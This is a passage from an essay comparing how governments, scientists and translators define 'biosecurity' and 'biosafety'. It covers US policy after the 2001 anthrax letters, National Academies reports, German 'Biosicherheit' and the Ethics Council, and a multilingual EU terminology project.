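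HSE soon contributed to a document that used the word differently. This was the government's evidence to the committee, the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills' *Memorandum 1*, which drew on eight departments and agencies and gives figures for December 2007. The government reserved "biosecurity" for reducing the risk of malicious use, and "biosafety" for containment that protects workers as well as people and animals outside. By these definitions, the broken drain at Pirbright was a biosafety failure. The 1998 order on animal pathogens came under biosafety, while an anti-terrorism law of 2001, which required about 400 laboratories to register, covered biosecurity.

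Even this paper isn't consistent, because its introduction says the reviews that followed the outbreak recommended better "containment and biosecurity". The committee noticed the confusion, quoted WHO's two definitions, and used "biorisk" when it meant both. HSE took over the inspection of laboratories that handle animal pathogens in 2008, and its web page *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* is now in the "biosafety" section of its website.

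WHO's use of "biosecurity" has moved closer to the one in HSE's old title. The 2024 guidance lists the "unintended release" of a biological agent as a biosecurity incident, and this includes virus escaping through a cracked pipe.

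## The United States after the 2001 anthrax letters: biosecurity as national security

WHO's 2006 definition of laboratory biosecurity mostly covers physical items that could be stolen from a building. By then, American scientists and officials were using "biosecurity" to cover much more, including published research, weapons programmes and epidemics. The word spread quickly after the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax powder killed five people, disrupted the US postal service and temporarily closed the Senate.

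The government began by tightening control of dangerous germs. According to NTI, it greatly expanded the Select Agent Program, which lists especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, to regulate anyone who possessed, used or transferred them. Attention later turned to staff. In 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons, had sent the letters alone. He died by suicide before prosecutors could indict him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, better locks would not have stopped the letters, because Ivins worked with anthrax as part of his job.

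### From freezers to journals

Locks and staff checks don't prevent the misuse of methods published in journals. In the late 1990s, Australian scientists tried to control mouse plagues by engineering a mousepox virus that would make the mice infertile. They added a gene for interleukin-4, a protein that affects the immune system, and the virus unexpectedly became very lethal. According to the National Academies' educational booklet *Understanding Biosecurity*, it killed even vaccinated mice.

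Mousepox is related to smallpox, so when the scientists published their results in 2001, critics feared that terrorists could use the same method to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Supporters replied that vaccine researchers needed to know that such a virus was possible. The journal's reviewers had not raised the risk of misuse, and its editor later reconsidered the decision to publish and stood by it. In 2002 another group built poliovirus from scratch, which suggested that attackers might one day be able to make a virus instead of stealing one.

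Epidemics began to be treated as security threats before the anthrax letters, because of AIDS. Koblentz begins his history in January 2000, when the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a health issue as a threat to international security. A month later the US National Security Council gave HIV/AIDS a similar status, which it had never given a disease. SARS followed in 2003, infecting more than 8,000 people and killing 774. In 2006 the White House's National Security Strategy put pandemics in the same category as terrorists acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. By then, anyone defining biosecurity had to decide whether to include epidemics that nobody had started on purpose.

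### The 2004 report

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink looked for ways to prevent the destructive use of biotechnology without obstructing legitimate research. The council carries out studies for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee described the problem as "the intentional use of biotechnology for destructive purposes" (quoted in Rappert).

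The committee said that seven kinds of experiment should need approval, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful drugs or make it more virulent. Scientists could do any of this work without meaning harm. The mousepox researchers, for example, were trying to reduce the number of mice. The committee was worried about the intentions of other people who might use the results.

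It proposed that Institutional Biosafety Committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions, review these experiments. The biosafety committees would therefore have to consider both whether modified bacteria might escape and whether a terrorist could exploit an experiment.

The National Research Council advised the government not to regulate scientific publishing and to trust scientists and journals to screen papers themselves. It reasoned that rules for American researchers alone would achieve little, because biological information and tools were available around the world. It therefore called for an International Forum on Biosecurity to encourage similar measures elsewhere. At the forum's second meeting, in Budapest in 2008, the word "biosecurity" itself caused difficulties.

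### A board for biodefence or biosecurity

Fink's committee also proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense to advise on the new system. The government eventually named it the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and *The Fink Report*, a teaching module from the Federation of American Scientists, uses that later name for the proposed body.

"Biosecurity" suited the board's work better than "biodefence", which usually means preparing for an attack, because much of that work would concern ordinary university research. Officials may have changed the name for that reason, or they may equally well have wanted to avoid a military-sounding title.

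The board's charter was signed on 4 March 2004, according to the National Institutes of Health's archived web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2004), and Rappert dates the board's launch to 2005. Koblentz quotes a version of the charter dated 16 March 2006.

In that version, the board is to provide advice, guidance and leadership on "biosecurity oversight of dual-use research". The charter defines dual-use research as biological research that has a legitimate purpose but may be misused to threaten public health or national security. Koblentz counts this among his four definitions of biosecurity, but the sentence he quotes defines only dual-use research. As with New Zealand's Biosecurity Act, readers have to work out the meaning of "biosecurity" from what the officials do.

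On that reading, biosecurity depends on the possibility of misuse, as it did for Fink's committee. Doctors and vets would deal with a new strain of bird flu that passed from ducks to farmers. The strain would concern the board only if there were a risk of misuse, for example if a scientist planned to publish a way of making it spread faster.

### The 2006 definition, clause by clause

Two years after the Fink report, another committee of the National Academies adopted a much broader definition in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006). Koblentz based his all-causes sense on this definition. Only some parts of it require anyone to intend harm.

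| Wording | What it covers | Must someone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Security against the "inadvertent" use | Harm that people cause by mistake | No |
| "inappropriate" use | Work with unforeseen dual-use consequences, such as an experiment with too little oversight | No |
| "intentional malicious or malevolent use" | Making or deploying biological weapons; "malevolent" implies an intent to kill or seriously injure, "malicious" an intent to do less damage | Yes |
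| "of potentially dangerous biological agents or biotechnology" | Techniques as well as organisms | Depends on the kind of use |
| "including the development, production, stockpiling, or use of biological weapons" | Programmes run by states, and attempts by terrorists | Yes |
| "as well as natural outbreaks of newly emergent and epidemic diseases" | Diseases such as SARS and pandemic influenza | No |

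The definition still includes deliberate harm but no longer distinguishes it from other kinds of harm. If an official announced a "biosecurity incident" in this sense, her listeners wouldn't know whether she needed the police, a safety inspector or a doctor.

The last clause also fits the sentence badly. The definition starts with kinds of "use", but a virus passing from a bat to a person is not a use of anything. The committee must have meant security against misuse and, separately, against natural outbreaks. Koblentz's quotation accidentally makes this problem harder to see by omitting the word "natural", though he still reads the definition as covering natural disease.

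Some kinds of harm fall outside the definition or near its edge. Malaria that kills about the same number of children in a region every year is neither newly emergent nor, in the usual sense, an epidemic. The leak at Pirbright is harder to classify, because nobody was using the virus when it escaped through the drains, yet the outbreak that followed wasn't natural. The committee presumably meant "inadvertent" use to include such accidents, but the wording is open to dispute.

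The committee also did not class deliberately creating a dangerous germ as "malicious" or "malevolent" use if a scientist did it to develop a defence against the germ, with no intent to cause harm. It admitted that such work was controversial and could add to the threat it was supposed to reduce.

So broad a definition is odd in this report, because the committee was asked to look five to ten years ahead for new biological weapons, and its official name referred to "Next Generation Biowarfare Threats". It discussed natural disease at length mainly to find out whether engineered germs could be worse. Some scientists argued that they couldn't, since an enormous number of designs had already arisen through evolution. The committee replied that evolution favors germs that multiply and spread, and illness is a side effect, so someone who set out to cause illness might find designs that evolution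 had not favored.

By this argument, natural disease is a useful standard for judging engineered disease. The committee's table of past epidemics puts deaths from the 1918 influenza at between 50 and 100 million, a total that would be hard for any weapon to match. But natural disease can serve as that standard without being a biosecurity threat itself, and in the chapter that contains the definition, the committee does not explain why it counts natural disease as one.

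The National Academies later used a narrower meaning. Their later booklet on biosecurity, subtitled "Protecting Against the Misuse of Science in Today's World", describes the subject as advancing the life sciences while reducing the risk that someone will use them to do harm. This is close to what Fink's committee had in mind in 2004. The booklet gives readers little reason to connect an ordinary flu season with biosecurity.

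### Biodefence

Biodefence is a state's preparation to detect, withstand and respond to a biological attack. Examples include stockpiles of smallpox vaccine, air sensors in railway stations and hospital drills. Biosecurity in the national-security sense includes this preparation as well as attempts to prevent an attack, for example by guarding pathogens or reviewing risky research.

Research meant to defend against biological weapons can also make accidents and misuse more likely. Testing a vaccine against a dangerous germ usually requires the germ or something like it. The National Academies committee under Fink expected the growing biodefence budget to pay for the research that posed the most severe dual-use dilemmas. By 2009, according to Koblentz, more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 high-containment laboratories in the United States. This growth created more places where an accident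 could happen and more employees who could misuse the germs, as Ivins was accused of doing.

The anthrax letters may themselves have been meant to promote biodefence. The FBI believed that Ivins, who worked on biodefence, was motivated partly by frustration with the slow development of anthrax vaccine. Koblentz suggests that he may have wanted to warn the country about biological weapons.

Other governments may also find it hard to tell a defensive laboratory from an offensive one. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of countries with declared biodefence programmes rose from 13 to 25. Koblentz warns that a state which feels threatened by a rival's programme may use it to justify its own weapons programme.

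In 2001 the US military made this suspicion worse by calling a new programme "biosurety". The programme sensibly combined safety, physical security, staff reliability and record-keeping, but the military had borrowed the idea from its programme for looking after nuclear weapons. Critics objected that the name might suggest that the United States had biological weapons too.

### The case for a narrow meaning

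Zmorzynska and Hunger thought confining "biosecurity" to protection against terrorists would mostly mean adopting WHO's 2006 laboratory definition. Systems such as biosafety committees, public health services and veterinary controls already dealt with other biological risks, and a new label would add little.

The fit with WHO's definition is looser than Zmorzynska and Hunger suggest. WHO was concerned with materials inside laboratories, including some, such as brewing yeast, that would be of no use to a terrorist. Its definition would be hard to apply to the mousepox paper, which their phrase "the misuse of scientific activities" easily covers.

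Their first objection to a broader meaning was secrecy. They feared that researchers under a security regime would share less, that peer review would suffer, and that poorer countries would lose access to knowledge they could not produce themselves. Other governments might also suspect that secret research was for weapons. These are serious harms, but most concern laboratory science, which would keep the security label under their proposal. A narrow definition would protect a malaria clinic from that label but do much less for a virologist who wanted to publish an experiment on transmission.

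Their second objection was about funding. They cited a 25-fold rise in funding for work on bacteria of security concern and a 20 per cent fall for HIV and tuberculosis. These figures came from a 2005 study by the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons. By the group's count, funding for hepatitis and malaria fell by even more.

Zmorzynska and Hunger give these changes as proportions, without dollar amounts, so the 25-fold rise could have started from a very small sum. The fall in HIV funding is harder to explain, because Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, and the institutes' total spending on AIDS research rose over that period. The Sunshine Project may have counted only certain grants. The figures are better evidence that funding for research on potential weapons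 rose sharply than that the money was taken from AIDS research.

Still, others shared the group's complaint. In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health, from scientists who thought biodefence was distorting research priorities.

The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003 may be a better example of the harm. As the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the government asked public health agencies to vaccinate 500,000 civilian health workers. The reasons were military, and no medical assessment had shown that the benefits of the vaccine outweighed its risks. Fewer than 40,000 people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme. The agencies lost time and some of their credibility preparing for a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories.

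### Koblentz's case for a broad one

Koblentz, who also describes the smallpox campaign, knew the drawbacks of mixing health with security, but he gives an example where the security label seems to have helped. After the UN Security Council took up AIDS in 2000, spending on the disease in developing countries grew from $1.5 billion that year to $10 billion in 2007. Peter Piot, who ran the UN's AIDS programme, said that many governments had come to see AIDS as a threat to stability as well as a problem of development and health.

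Piot had an interest in praising a decision that helped his cause, and treatment was also becoming cheaper during those years, so the Security Council can't take all the credit. The example does show that labelling some diseases as security threats need not leave everyday diseases short of money, depending on which diseases get the label. Some of the predictions that led to AIDS getting the label also proved wrong. Infection rates in African armies were only slightly higher than among civilians, and UN peacekeeping grew from 18,000 personnel in 2000 to more than 90,000 in 2009 instead of collapsing.

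Koblentz wanted a broad definition mainly so that people could compare risks. He didn't simply place natural, accidental and deliberate harm on one scale, as some other writers had done, because he thought such a scale treated very different attackers alike. Governments could build effective biological weapons but had strong reasons not to use them. Some terrorists wanted to kill thousands of people but had not shown that they could do it with disease. Ordinary criminals generally had neither the ability nor the wish to kill so many people this way.

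He therefore sorts threats by their source and by who is most at risk.

| Source | Mainly a threat to states | Mainly a threat to individuals and communities |
|---|---|---|
| States | Biological warfare against other states | Attacks on rebels and dissidents |
| Terrorists, criminals and scientists | Bioterrorism; dual-use research | Poisoning for personal gain; laboratory accidents |
| Nature | Pandemics | Other epidemics, and diseases that are always present |

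Koblentz finds that when governments have used biological weapons in recent decades, they have used them against their own opponents rather than other countries. Rhodesia used them against rebels in the late 1970s, and South Africa used them against anti-apartheid activists in the 1980s. His table puts scientists in the same row as terrorists, although a scientist who has an accident means no harm. Malaria and tuberculosis appear in the last box, and Koblentz says that they do not directly threaten national or international security. He assigns them to the separate field of "health security".

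Koblentz and his opponents therefore disagree less than their definitions suggest. He defines biosecurity very broadly, then divides it by attacker, victim and severity. Like Zmorzynska and Hunger, he would ultimately leave most everyday disease to the health services.

Koblentz's argument for comparing risks is strong. A government that judged a new biodefence laboratory only by its value against terrorists would overlook the added danger of accidents and insiders. It would also overlook cheap measures that work against several threats at once. Koblentz most favours disease surveillance, because doctors need to spot an outbreak early whether it came from a bat, a laboratory leak or an attacker.

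But officials could make these comparisons without calling everything "biosecurity". Koblentz himself praises "biorisk management" in laboratories and "public health emergency preparedness" outside them. Each covers several causes of harm, and neither requires a doctor to describe influenza as a security threat. Most of the problems that Zmorzynska and Hunger describe come from the shared word, so officials could avoid them and still benefit from a shared framework.

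Talk of security can encourage the attacks it is meant to prevent. American troops in Afghanistan found a memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaida's second-in-command, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy these weapons were to make. This is a reason for officials to choose their words carefully, but it is a stronger argument against alarming speeches about bioterrorism than against either definition of biosecurity.

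### Current usage

NTI's definition is close to the narrow side of this argument because it leaves out the "inadvertent" use with which the 2006 definition begins. But it is broader than Zmorzynska and Hunger's proposal because it covers governments as well as terrorists. NTI says it wanted a definition that could keep up with technology. CRISPR gene editing, a method published in 2012, made it easier to alter organisms, and a list of known pathogens is of limited use against pathogens that do not yet exist.

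NTI works on accidents and lists accidental release among the risks it wants to reduce, but it does not call that part of its work biosecurity.

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, tend to use the word "biosecurity" more broadly. Their main concern is the size of a disaster. Many have adopted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2017 definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", which covers natural, deliberate and accidental events that could overwhelm governments. They often worry most about engineered pandemics, but many of the measures they support, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, would work against any airborne germ. They also give large sums for malaria nets, which they usually class as global health rather than biosecurity.

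British governments have used "biosecurity" in several senses at once. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy and its 2023 successor both cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. In 2020 ministers set up a Joint Biosecurity Centre to analyse the spread of COVID-19, without suggesting that Britain was under attack. The Plant Biosecurity Strategy, also from 2023, deals with plant pests and diseases, which is closer to how New Zealand inspectors use the word.

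In the United States, "biodefence" has broadened in much the same way as "biosecurity" did in 2006. The National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 covered natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, as did the version that replaced it in 2022. An American official may therefore describe preparations for a natural flu pandemic as biodefence. An executive order of May 2025 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous instead named safety and security separately in its title, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*.

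American policy on AI usually uses "biosecurity" in a narrower sense. The "Invest in Biosecurity" section of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. The plan proposes that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are. It also calls on the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks. Like Fink's committee, it focuses throughout on deliberate misuse.

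Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, often describes the same concern as "chemical and biological misuse". The phrase is clumsier than "biosecurity", but readers are unlikely to think it refers to keeping out farm pests such as fruit flies.

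## German Biosicherheit and seven European languages compared

A British official can call a biological risk a matter of "safety", "security" or "misuse", but a German official has fewer options because the everyday word "Sicherheit" means both safety and security. A seat belt is a "Sicherheitsgurt" and a high-security lock is a "Sicherheitsschloss". "Biosicherheit" therefore covers both protecting laboratory staff from a virus and preventing its theft.

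Context usually shows whether "Sicherheit" means safety or security. "Arbeitssicherheit" is about accidents at work, and "Sicherheitspolitik" is about armies and alliances. Context helps less with "Biosicherheit", or with "KI-Sicherheit" for AI, because specialists in those fields worry about both accidents and attackers. German nuclear regulators use "Sicherheit" for preventing accidents and "Sicherung" for guarding against theft and sabotage. A matching "Biosicherung" would be easy to form, but it hasn't become the usual word for laboratory biosecurity.

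German farmers and vets also use Biosicherheit in the farm and border sense. African swine fever reached wild boar in Brandenburg in September 2020. A vet who now tells a pig farmer to improve his Biosicherheit means better fences and cleaner boots.

### Biologische Sicherheit

Lawyers who deal with genetic engineering tend to use the longer phrase "biologische Sicherheit". It appears in the German title of the Cartagena Protocol and in the name of the Zentrale Kommission für die Biologische Sicherheit, the expert body that advises on how strictly laboratories must contain modified organisms. In March 2013 the commission issued a recommendation on genetic engineering work with dangerous bird flu viruses that might spread efficiently through the air between mammals. Such work belongs in the highest of Germany's four safety levels. "Biosafety" is the right translation in all these cases.

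Turning that into a rule would be risky. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment has a department for biologische Sicherheit, which works on germs in food, while the Zentrum für Biologische Sicherheit helped Germany prepare for biological attacks. Lenz and Richter (2009), in *Disaster response to the release of biohazardous agents*, call the centre the "Center for Biological Safety", although the passage is about bioterrorism and both accidental and deliberate releases. An English reader could take it for an office that deals with laboratory safety. The centre has since replaced "Sicherheit" in its name with "Gefahren", meaning dangers, which avoids the problem.

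### The Ethics Council borrows from English

In 2012 two research groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced mutated H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. The American biosecurity board that grew out of the Fink report first recommended withholding important methods and data, then agreed to publication of revised papers. Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory and that a terrorist would copy the method.

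That summer the German government asked the Deutscher Ethikrat, or German Ethics Council, for an opinion on Biosicherheit and the freedom of research. German has only one word for protection against unintended harm and protection against misuse, so the council's *Biosicherheit* (2014) uses the English words "Biosafety" for the first and "Biosecurity" for the second. It keeps "Biosicherheit" as an umbrella term for passages where the difference doesn't matter.

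This umbrella term is narrower than the all-causes sense of "biosecurity", because the council limits it to dangers connected with handling biological agents. A flu virus that spreads from wild ducks to hens without human help would fall outside it. In a footnote, the council mentions two other possible umbrella terms, one based on WHO's "biorisk" and the other on the American "biosurety". The German for "biosurety" is "Biogewissheit", from "Gewissheit", meaning certainty.

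The council would have had difficulty describing German law without the English words "biosafety" and "biosecurity", because Biosicherheit can mean either. A council spokesperson told Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, that the government had asked about Biosicherheit, or more precisely about biosecurity. Germany already had many rules, the spokesperson said, but they dealt mainly with biosafety, meaning accidents in laboratories.

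The choice of meaning also affects how many people a rule would cover. The council estimated that Germany has fewer than ten research projects a year whose results others could directly misuse to do serious harm. This is a rough figure, extrapolated from an American review that had found ten. Biosafety, by contrast, concerns every laboratory that handles dangerous microbes.

The council notes that access controls meant to prevent accidents also keep out thieves, but that if scientists withhold a finding to prevent misuse, biosafety planners can't learn from it.

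The council didn't keep strictly to its own vocabulary. Some chapter headings describe research as "Biosecurity-relevante" and others as "biosicherheitsrelevante". Under the council's rule, the second adjective should be broader and include experiments that are dangerous only because of accidents, but the council seems to use the two almost interchangeably. In the introduction, for example, it uses the second adjective for the subject of a WHO conference on dual-use research of concern.

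The Deutscher Ethikrat's press release, *Ethikrat legt Stellungnahme zur Biosicherheit vor* (2014), made the distinction harder to keep. Its headline uses only the German word Biosicherheit, and its first sentence is a question about research that bioterrorists or other criminals could misuse. A journalist reading quickly would have concluded that Biosicherheit means protection from terrorists.

Other German scientists left out "bio". In June 2014 the national academy of sciences, Leopoldina, and the German Research Foundation published recommendations on "sicherheitsrelevante Forschung", usually translated as "security-relevant research". The adjective is as ambiguous as "Sicherheit", the noun it comes from, but the phrase is distinct from the word farmers use and can include risky work outside biology.

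### Translating it back

The council also published an English edition, *Biosecurity* (2014), translated by Charles Warcup. The German text has three terms, but the English has two. In the German, the council had borrowed the English word "Biosecurity" for protection against misuse, to distinguish it from the umbrella term "Biosicherheit". The translation uses "biosecurity" for both, so English readers can't tell from the word alone which term the council used.

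The umbrella definition also became wider in English. The German covers dangers connected with "Umgang", or handling, while the English covers hazards that "may arise in connection with biological agents". Read literally, the English could include hazards that involve no handling, such as those from wild ducks. Few readers would be misled, because the rest of the document is plainly about research, but a glossary that copied the English definition would not match the German.

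The bird flu researchers had suspended their work for a year. The council writes that the resumed research in the United States came under "neue Richtlinien zur Biosicherheit", which is "new regulations on biosecurity" in the English edition. "Richtlinien" are often guidelines, which may not be binding, and "Biosicherheit" here could concern escapes, misuse or both. A virologist reading the English might expect a review of whether she could publish, but the German could equally refer to a rule about the air filters in her laboratory.

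In a statute, the choice between "biosafety" and "biosecurity" could decide whether someone had broken the law. Suppose a German regulation contained this invented sentence: "Der Betreiber hat die Biosicherheit des Labors zu gewährleisten." One translator might write, "The operator must ensure the biosafety of the laboratory," and another might write "biosecurity" instead. If an employee walked out with a vial and sold it, an operator with excellent filters but poor locks would have breached the second version but probably not the first. A leaking drain would breach the first but probably not the second. A cautious translator could write "biosafety and biosecurity", but that would impose both duties when the legislators may have meant only one.

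The English edition contains a small example of the same difficulty. Warcup translates "Sicherheit und Gesundheitsschutz", in the title of a German ordinance that protects employees who work with biological agents, as "Security and Health Protection". "Safety" would be the normal word, since the ordinance is about workers catching infections. The error is in a footnote and changes nobody's duties, but it could lead a foreign lawyer looking for German rules on theft to the wrong law.

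### The AniBioThreat database

*Separated by a Common Language* (Andersson, Tomuzia and colleagues, 2013) looked at the same kind of confusion in seven languages. Its 14 authors were working on AniBioThreat, an EU-funded project on preparing for bioterrorism, and came from veterinary, food, public health and emergency bodies in Sweden, Germany, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. The title refers to an old joke about Britain and America, and the team found that the two countries' vocabularies also differed more than it had expected.

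The team's explanation is that each profession has an "implicit ontology", an unspoken understanding of how its words and ideas fit together. People in the same office share one, so they can speak briefly and be understood. Misunderstandings arise when a speaker wrongly assumes that a listener from another profession shares it. For example, a police officer asked for a "threat assessment" may study what a hostile group intends and is able to do, while a public health official may consider a natural outbreak.

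The team asked specialists which terms mattered most when different professions had to talk to each other. It gave low priority to the names of chemicals and microbes, and to techniques that only one discipline used. For each term, the database records a definition, its source, the field it came from, and related terms that might be confused with it. It also records three kinds of relationship between concepts. In the team's example, biosafety and biosecurity are parts of biorisk management, biorisk management is related to biorisk, and biorisk is a kind of risk.

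By 23 October 2012 the database had 683 records. Of these, 543 had English definitions, covering 401 distinct terms. The largest sources were the International Organization for Standardization, with 139 definitions, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, with 110. WHO's guidance on laboratory biosecurity supplied four.

The collection had 543 English definitions for 401 terms, so at most 142 terms could have had more than one. At least 259 terms had exactly one, so the collection showed no disagreement over most of the vocabulary. But the team had not searched for every definition of every term, and officials constantly use some of the words whose definitions did vary, such as "risk" and "threat".

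### The terminology workshop

The Swedish Centre for Terminology helped the team analyse the terms. It also suggested a meeting, where people from several organisations tried to agree on definitions of risk, threat and hazard, and of their analysis and management, rather than of biosafety and biosecurity. Andersson and colleagues report no agreed definitions from the meeting.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission treats identifying a hazard as part of risk assessment, whereas the World Organisation for Animal Health treats it as a separate step. Elsewhere, people have swapped the terms "risk assessment" and "risk analysis" while describing much the same process.

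The terminologists thought that some of the entries were not really terms. In their view, a word becomes a term only when the concept behind it has clear boundaries. Substances, organisms and measurements usually meet that test. A translator can be confident that English "anthrax", German "Milzbrand" and French "charbon" name the same disease, because one bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, causes it. A germ may still have several names, but a list of synonyms deals with that. For example, the strain of *E. coli* behind a large outbreak in Germany in 2011 is called "STEC" or "VTEC" by people who classify it by its toxin and "EHEC" by those who classify it by symptoms.

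Words for aims and activities, such as "biosecurity", are harder to define than the names of bacteria, which a translator can look up. The team found that it could often define such words precisely only within a particular procedure.

### Seven languages

Andersson and colleagues compared English with six other languages. These are their entries for biosafety and biosecurity, with brackets as in the original.

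| Language | Preventing unintentional release | Preventing intentional actions |
|---|---|---|
| English | Biosafety; biosecurity | Biosecurity |
| Italian | Biosicurezza | Bioprotezione (biosicurezza) |
| German | Biosicherheit | Biosicherheit |
| Swedish | Biosäkerhet | Biosäkerhet (bioskydd) |
| Dutch | Biosafety | Biosecurity |
| French | Sécurité biologique | Sûreté biologique or biosécurité |
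| Danish | Biosikkerhed | Biosikring |

English "biosecurity" is in both columns because some users, including the FAO, also apply it to unintentional events. The farm sense gets only a footnote, which is surprising in a project with so many vets. The German row has "Biosicherheit" in both columns, and a third column for farms would have had the same word.

English, however, is less precise than German in its use of "threat", which can mean a spoken threat, an enemy's hostile intention or a natural danger. German has a separate word for each ("Drohung", "Bedrohung" and "Gefahr"), and Dutch makes a similar three-way distinction. A German translator may therefore be unsure what an American means by "threat", just as an American is unsure what a German means by "Biosicherheit".

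The table records expert opinions, not how often people use each word. Project members often did the translating themselves, and nearly all the translations in the database were into German or Swedish. The French row deserves the most caution, and the French pair needs better evidence. None of the authors worked at a French institution, and they give "danger" for all three kinds of threat, although the ordinary French word for a spoken threat is "menace".

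### Biosikring, bioskydd and bioprotezione

Danish separates safety from security most neatly. "Sikkerhed" can mean either, like German "Sicherheit", but "sikring" means the act of securing something, so "biosikring" suggests locks and guards. German writers could have formed "Biosicherung" in the same way. Andersson and colleagues list "biosikring" as the only Danish word for the prevention of intentional acts.

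The Danish state probably helped the word *biosikring* catch on. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an article about a Swiss initiative, describes Denmark as one of the first countries to bring a specific biosecurity law into force. The Center for Biosikring og Bioberedskab administers the law, and laboratories need its permission to hold certain dangerous materials, so laboratory managers learn the word when they apply. Confirming the law's influence would require comparing Danish texts from before and after it, since officials may have adopted a word that scientists already used.

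Swedish "bioskydd" was less established in 2013. "Skydd" means protection, and "bioskydd" serves the same purpose as "biosikring", but Andersson and colleagues put it in brackets after "biosäkerhet", which Swedes also use for biosafety. Their choice is some evidence of Swedish usage, because several of them worked for Swedish agencies.

In Italian the order is reversed, with "bioprotezione" first and "biosicurezza" in brackets as the alternative. But "biosicurezza" remains the standard word on Italian farms for keeping out disease. Without context, it could mean laboratory containment, laboratory security or disease prevention on farms.

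In the table, Dutch speakers use the English words. The Netherlands has a government office called Bureau Biosecurity, which advises on the misuse of pathogens. Dutch also has its own words, and Belgian officials who write in Dutch use "bioveiligheid" for biosafety. Borrowing is quick, and it worked for the German Ethics Council, but the English word keeps its other meanings. To a Dutch pig farmer, "biosecurity" means precautions against disease, such as those for boots and delivery lorries.

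### How much harm it does

Andersson and colleagues warn that misunderstandings between professions and languages can cause "fatal problems" in a bioterrorist attack, citing a 2009 European research report. More specifically, they say that in exercises and real incidents, uncertainty about definitions may impair decisions and delay a coordinated response, citing a 2010 evaluation of an exercise called BIOSHIELD Global.

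That is weak support, because they don't say who misunderstood whom, which decision suffered or how long the delay was. Their examples, "bioterrorism" and "biocrime", both involve deliberate harm, so a dispute over those words would tell us nothing about people who confuse a leak with a theft because one word covers both. Two police forces might, for instance, disagree about which of the two they faced, and so about whether a counter-terrorism unit should take charge.

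The setting of the exercise is also uncertain. In August 2010, Interpol and the Netherlands described a joint exercise planned for the Netherlands that November, according to BWPP's *MX report #4* (2010), a daily bulletin from a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention. That exercise may have been BIOSHIELD Global. A U.S. Department of Health and Human Services web page lists an exercise with a similar name, Southern Caucasus BioShield 2010, held in Tbilisi on 11 and 12 May, but only the name connects it with the evaluation.

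These were tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented attack. The bulletin lists recommendations from several of them. The organisers wanted better planning and training before an incident, more effective communication between agencies, and faster identification of diseases. The list does not mention disputed definitions. Participants in Black ICE II, which Switzerland and the United States held in Montreux in September 2009, discussed how to streamline and standardise communication between governments and international organisations, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2010). Vocabulary may have been part of that, but the paper focuses on getting information to the right people.

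There is therefore good evidence that professions use the same words differently, but only weak evidence that this has ever harmed the response to an outbreak. This is unsurprising, because biological attacks are rare, and after a bad response investigators would find it hard to tell whether the cause was a misunderstood word or a practical failure such as a missing phone number.

Some of the quarrels that Andersson and colleagues saw were more about who could claim a task than about misunderstanding. People objected when another organisation claimed to do "threat assessment", "evaluation of evidence" or "risk management", because under some definitions these tasks belong exclusively to the police, the courts and the official risk manager respectively. A police officer who tells a vet to stop calling his work a threat assessment may know exactly what the vet means, so clearer definitions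 wouldn't settle their dispute.

### Awareness instead of a common definition

In their terminology project, Andersson and colleagues concluded that recommending standard definitions was impractical, at least in the short term. "Biosecurity" is already a technical term in several fields, so a definition that suited all of them would be very broad and would probably not match how anyone uses the word. They thought such a definition could even mislead people unless it came with references to the narrower ones.

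Shared definitions would also leave out much of what specialists know. To a vet, "epizootic" means that a disease is spreading among animals, but also brings to mind the laws on what must happen next. A police officer could learn the definition without knowing those laws.

The team therefore recommended teaching people to notice that others may use a word differently, to say which sense they mean, and to speak plainly to outsiders. It also wanted a searchable "glossary of glossaries" and entries arranged by concept rather than by term. The EU's glossary of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terms, launched in November 2012 with translations into 23 languages, had a single entry for each term. Andersson and colleagues would list "Biosicherheit" once with "biosafety" and again with "biosecurity", so that a translator who looked it up would see that she had to choose between them.

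This is sensible advice for meetings and emergencies, where anyone in doubt can ask. But it is based on the team's experience in one project, and nobody tested whether trained officials misunderstand each other less. Awareness also fades as staff change jobs. A term with its own office and application forms, like biosikring in Denmark, depends less on people's memories.

Laws need explicit definitions because a judge can't ask the drafters what they meant. Andersson and colleagues accept that regulations and agreements must not rely on unspoken knowledge, and they say that authors should define a term or state whose definition they are using. A law can define "biosecurity" for its own purposes without fixing the word's meaning elsewhere.

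### One EU law, several words

The EU's Animal Health Law of 2016 defines biosecurity as management and physical measures that reduce the risk of diseases entering, developing in, or spreading within or from an animal population or a place. This is the farm and border sense. It would cover the muddy lorry leaving Pirbright better than WHO's 2006 definition did, because it includes disease spreading from a place as well as into one.

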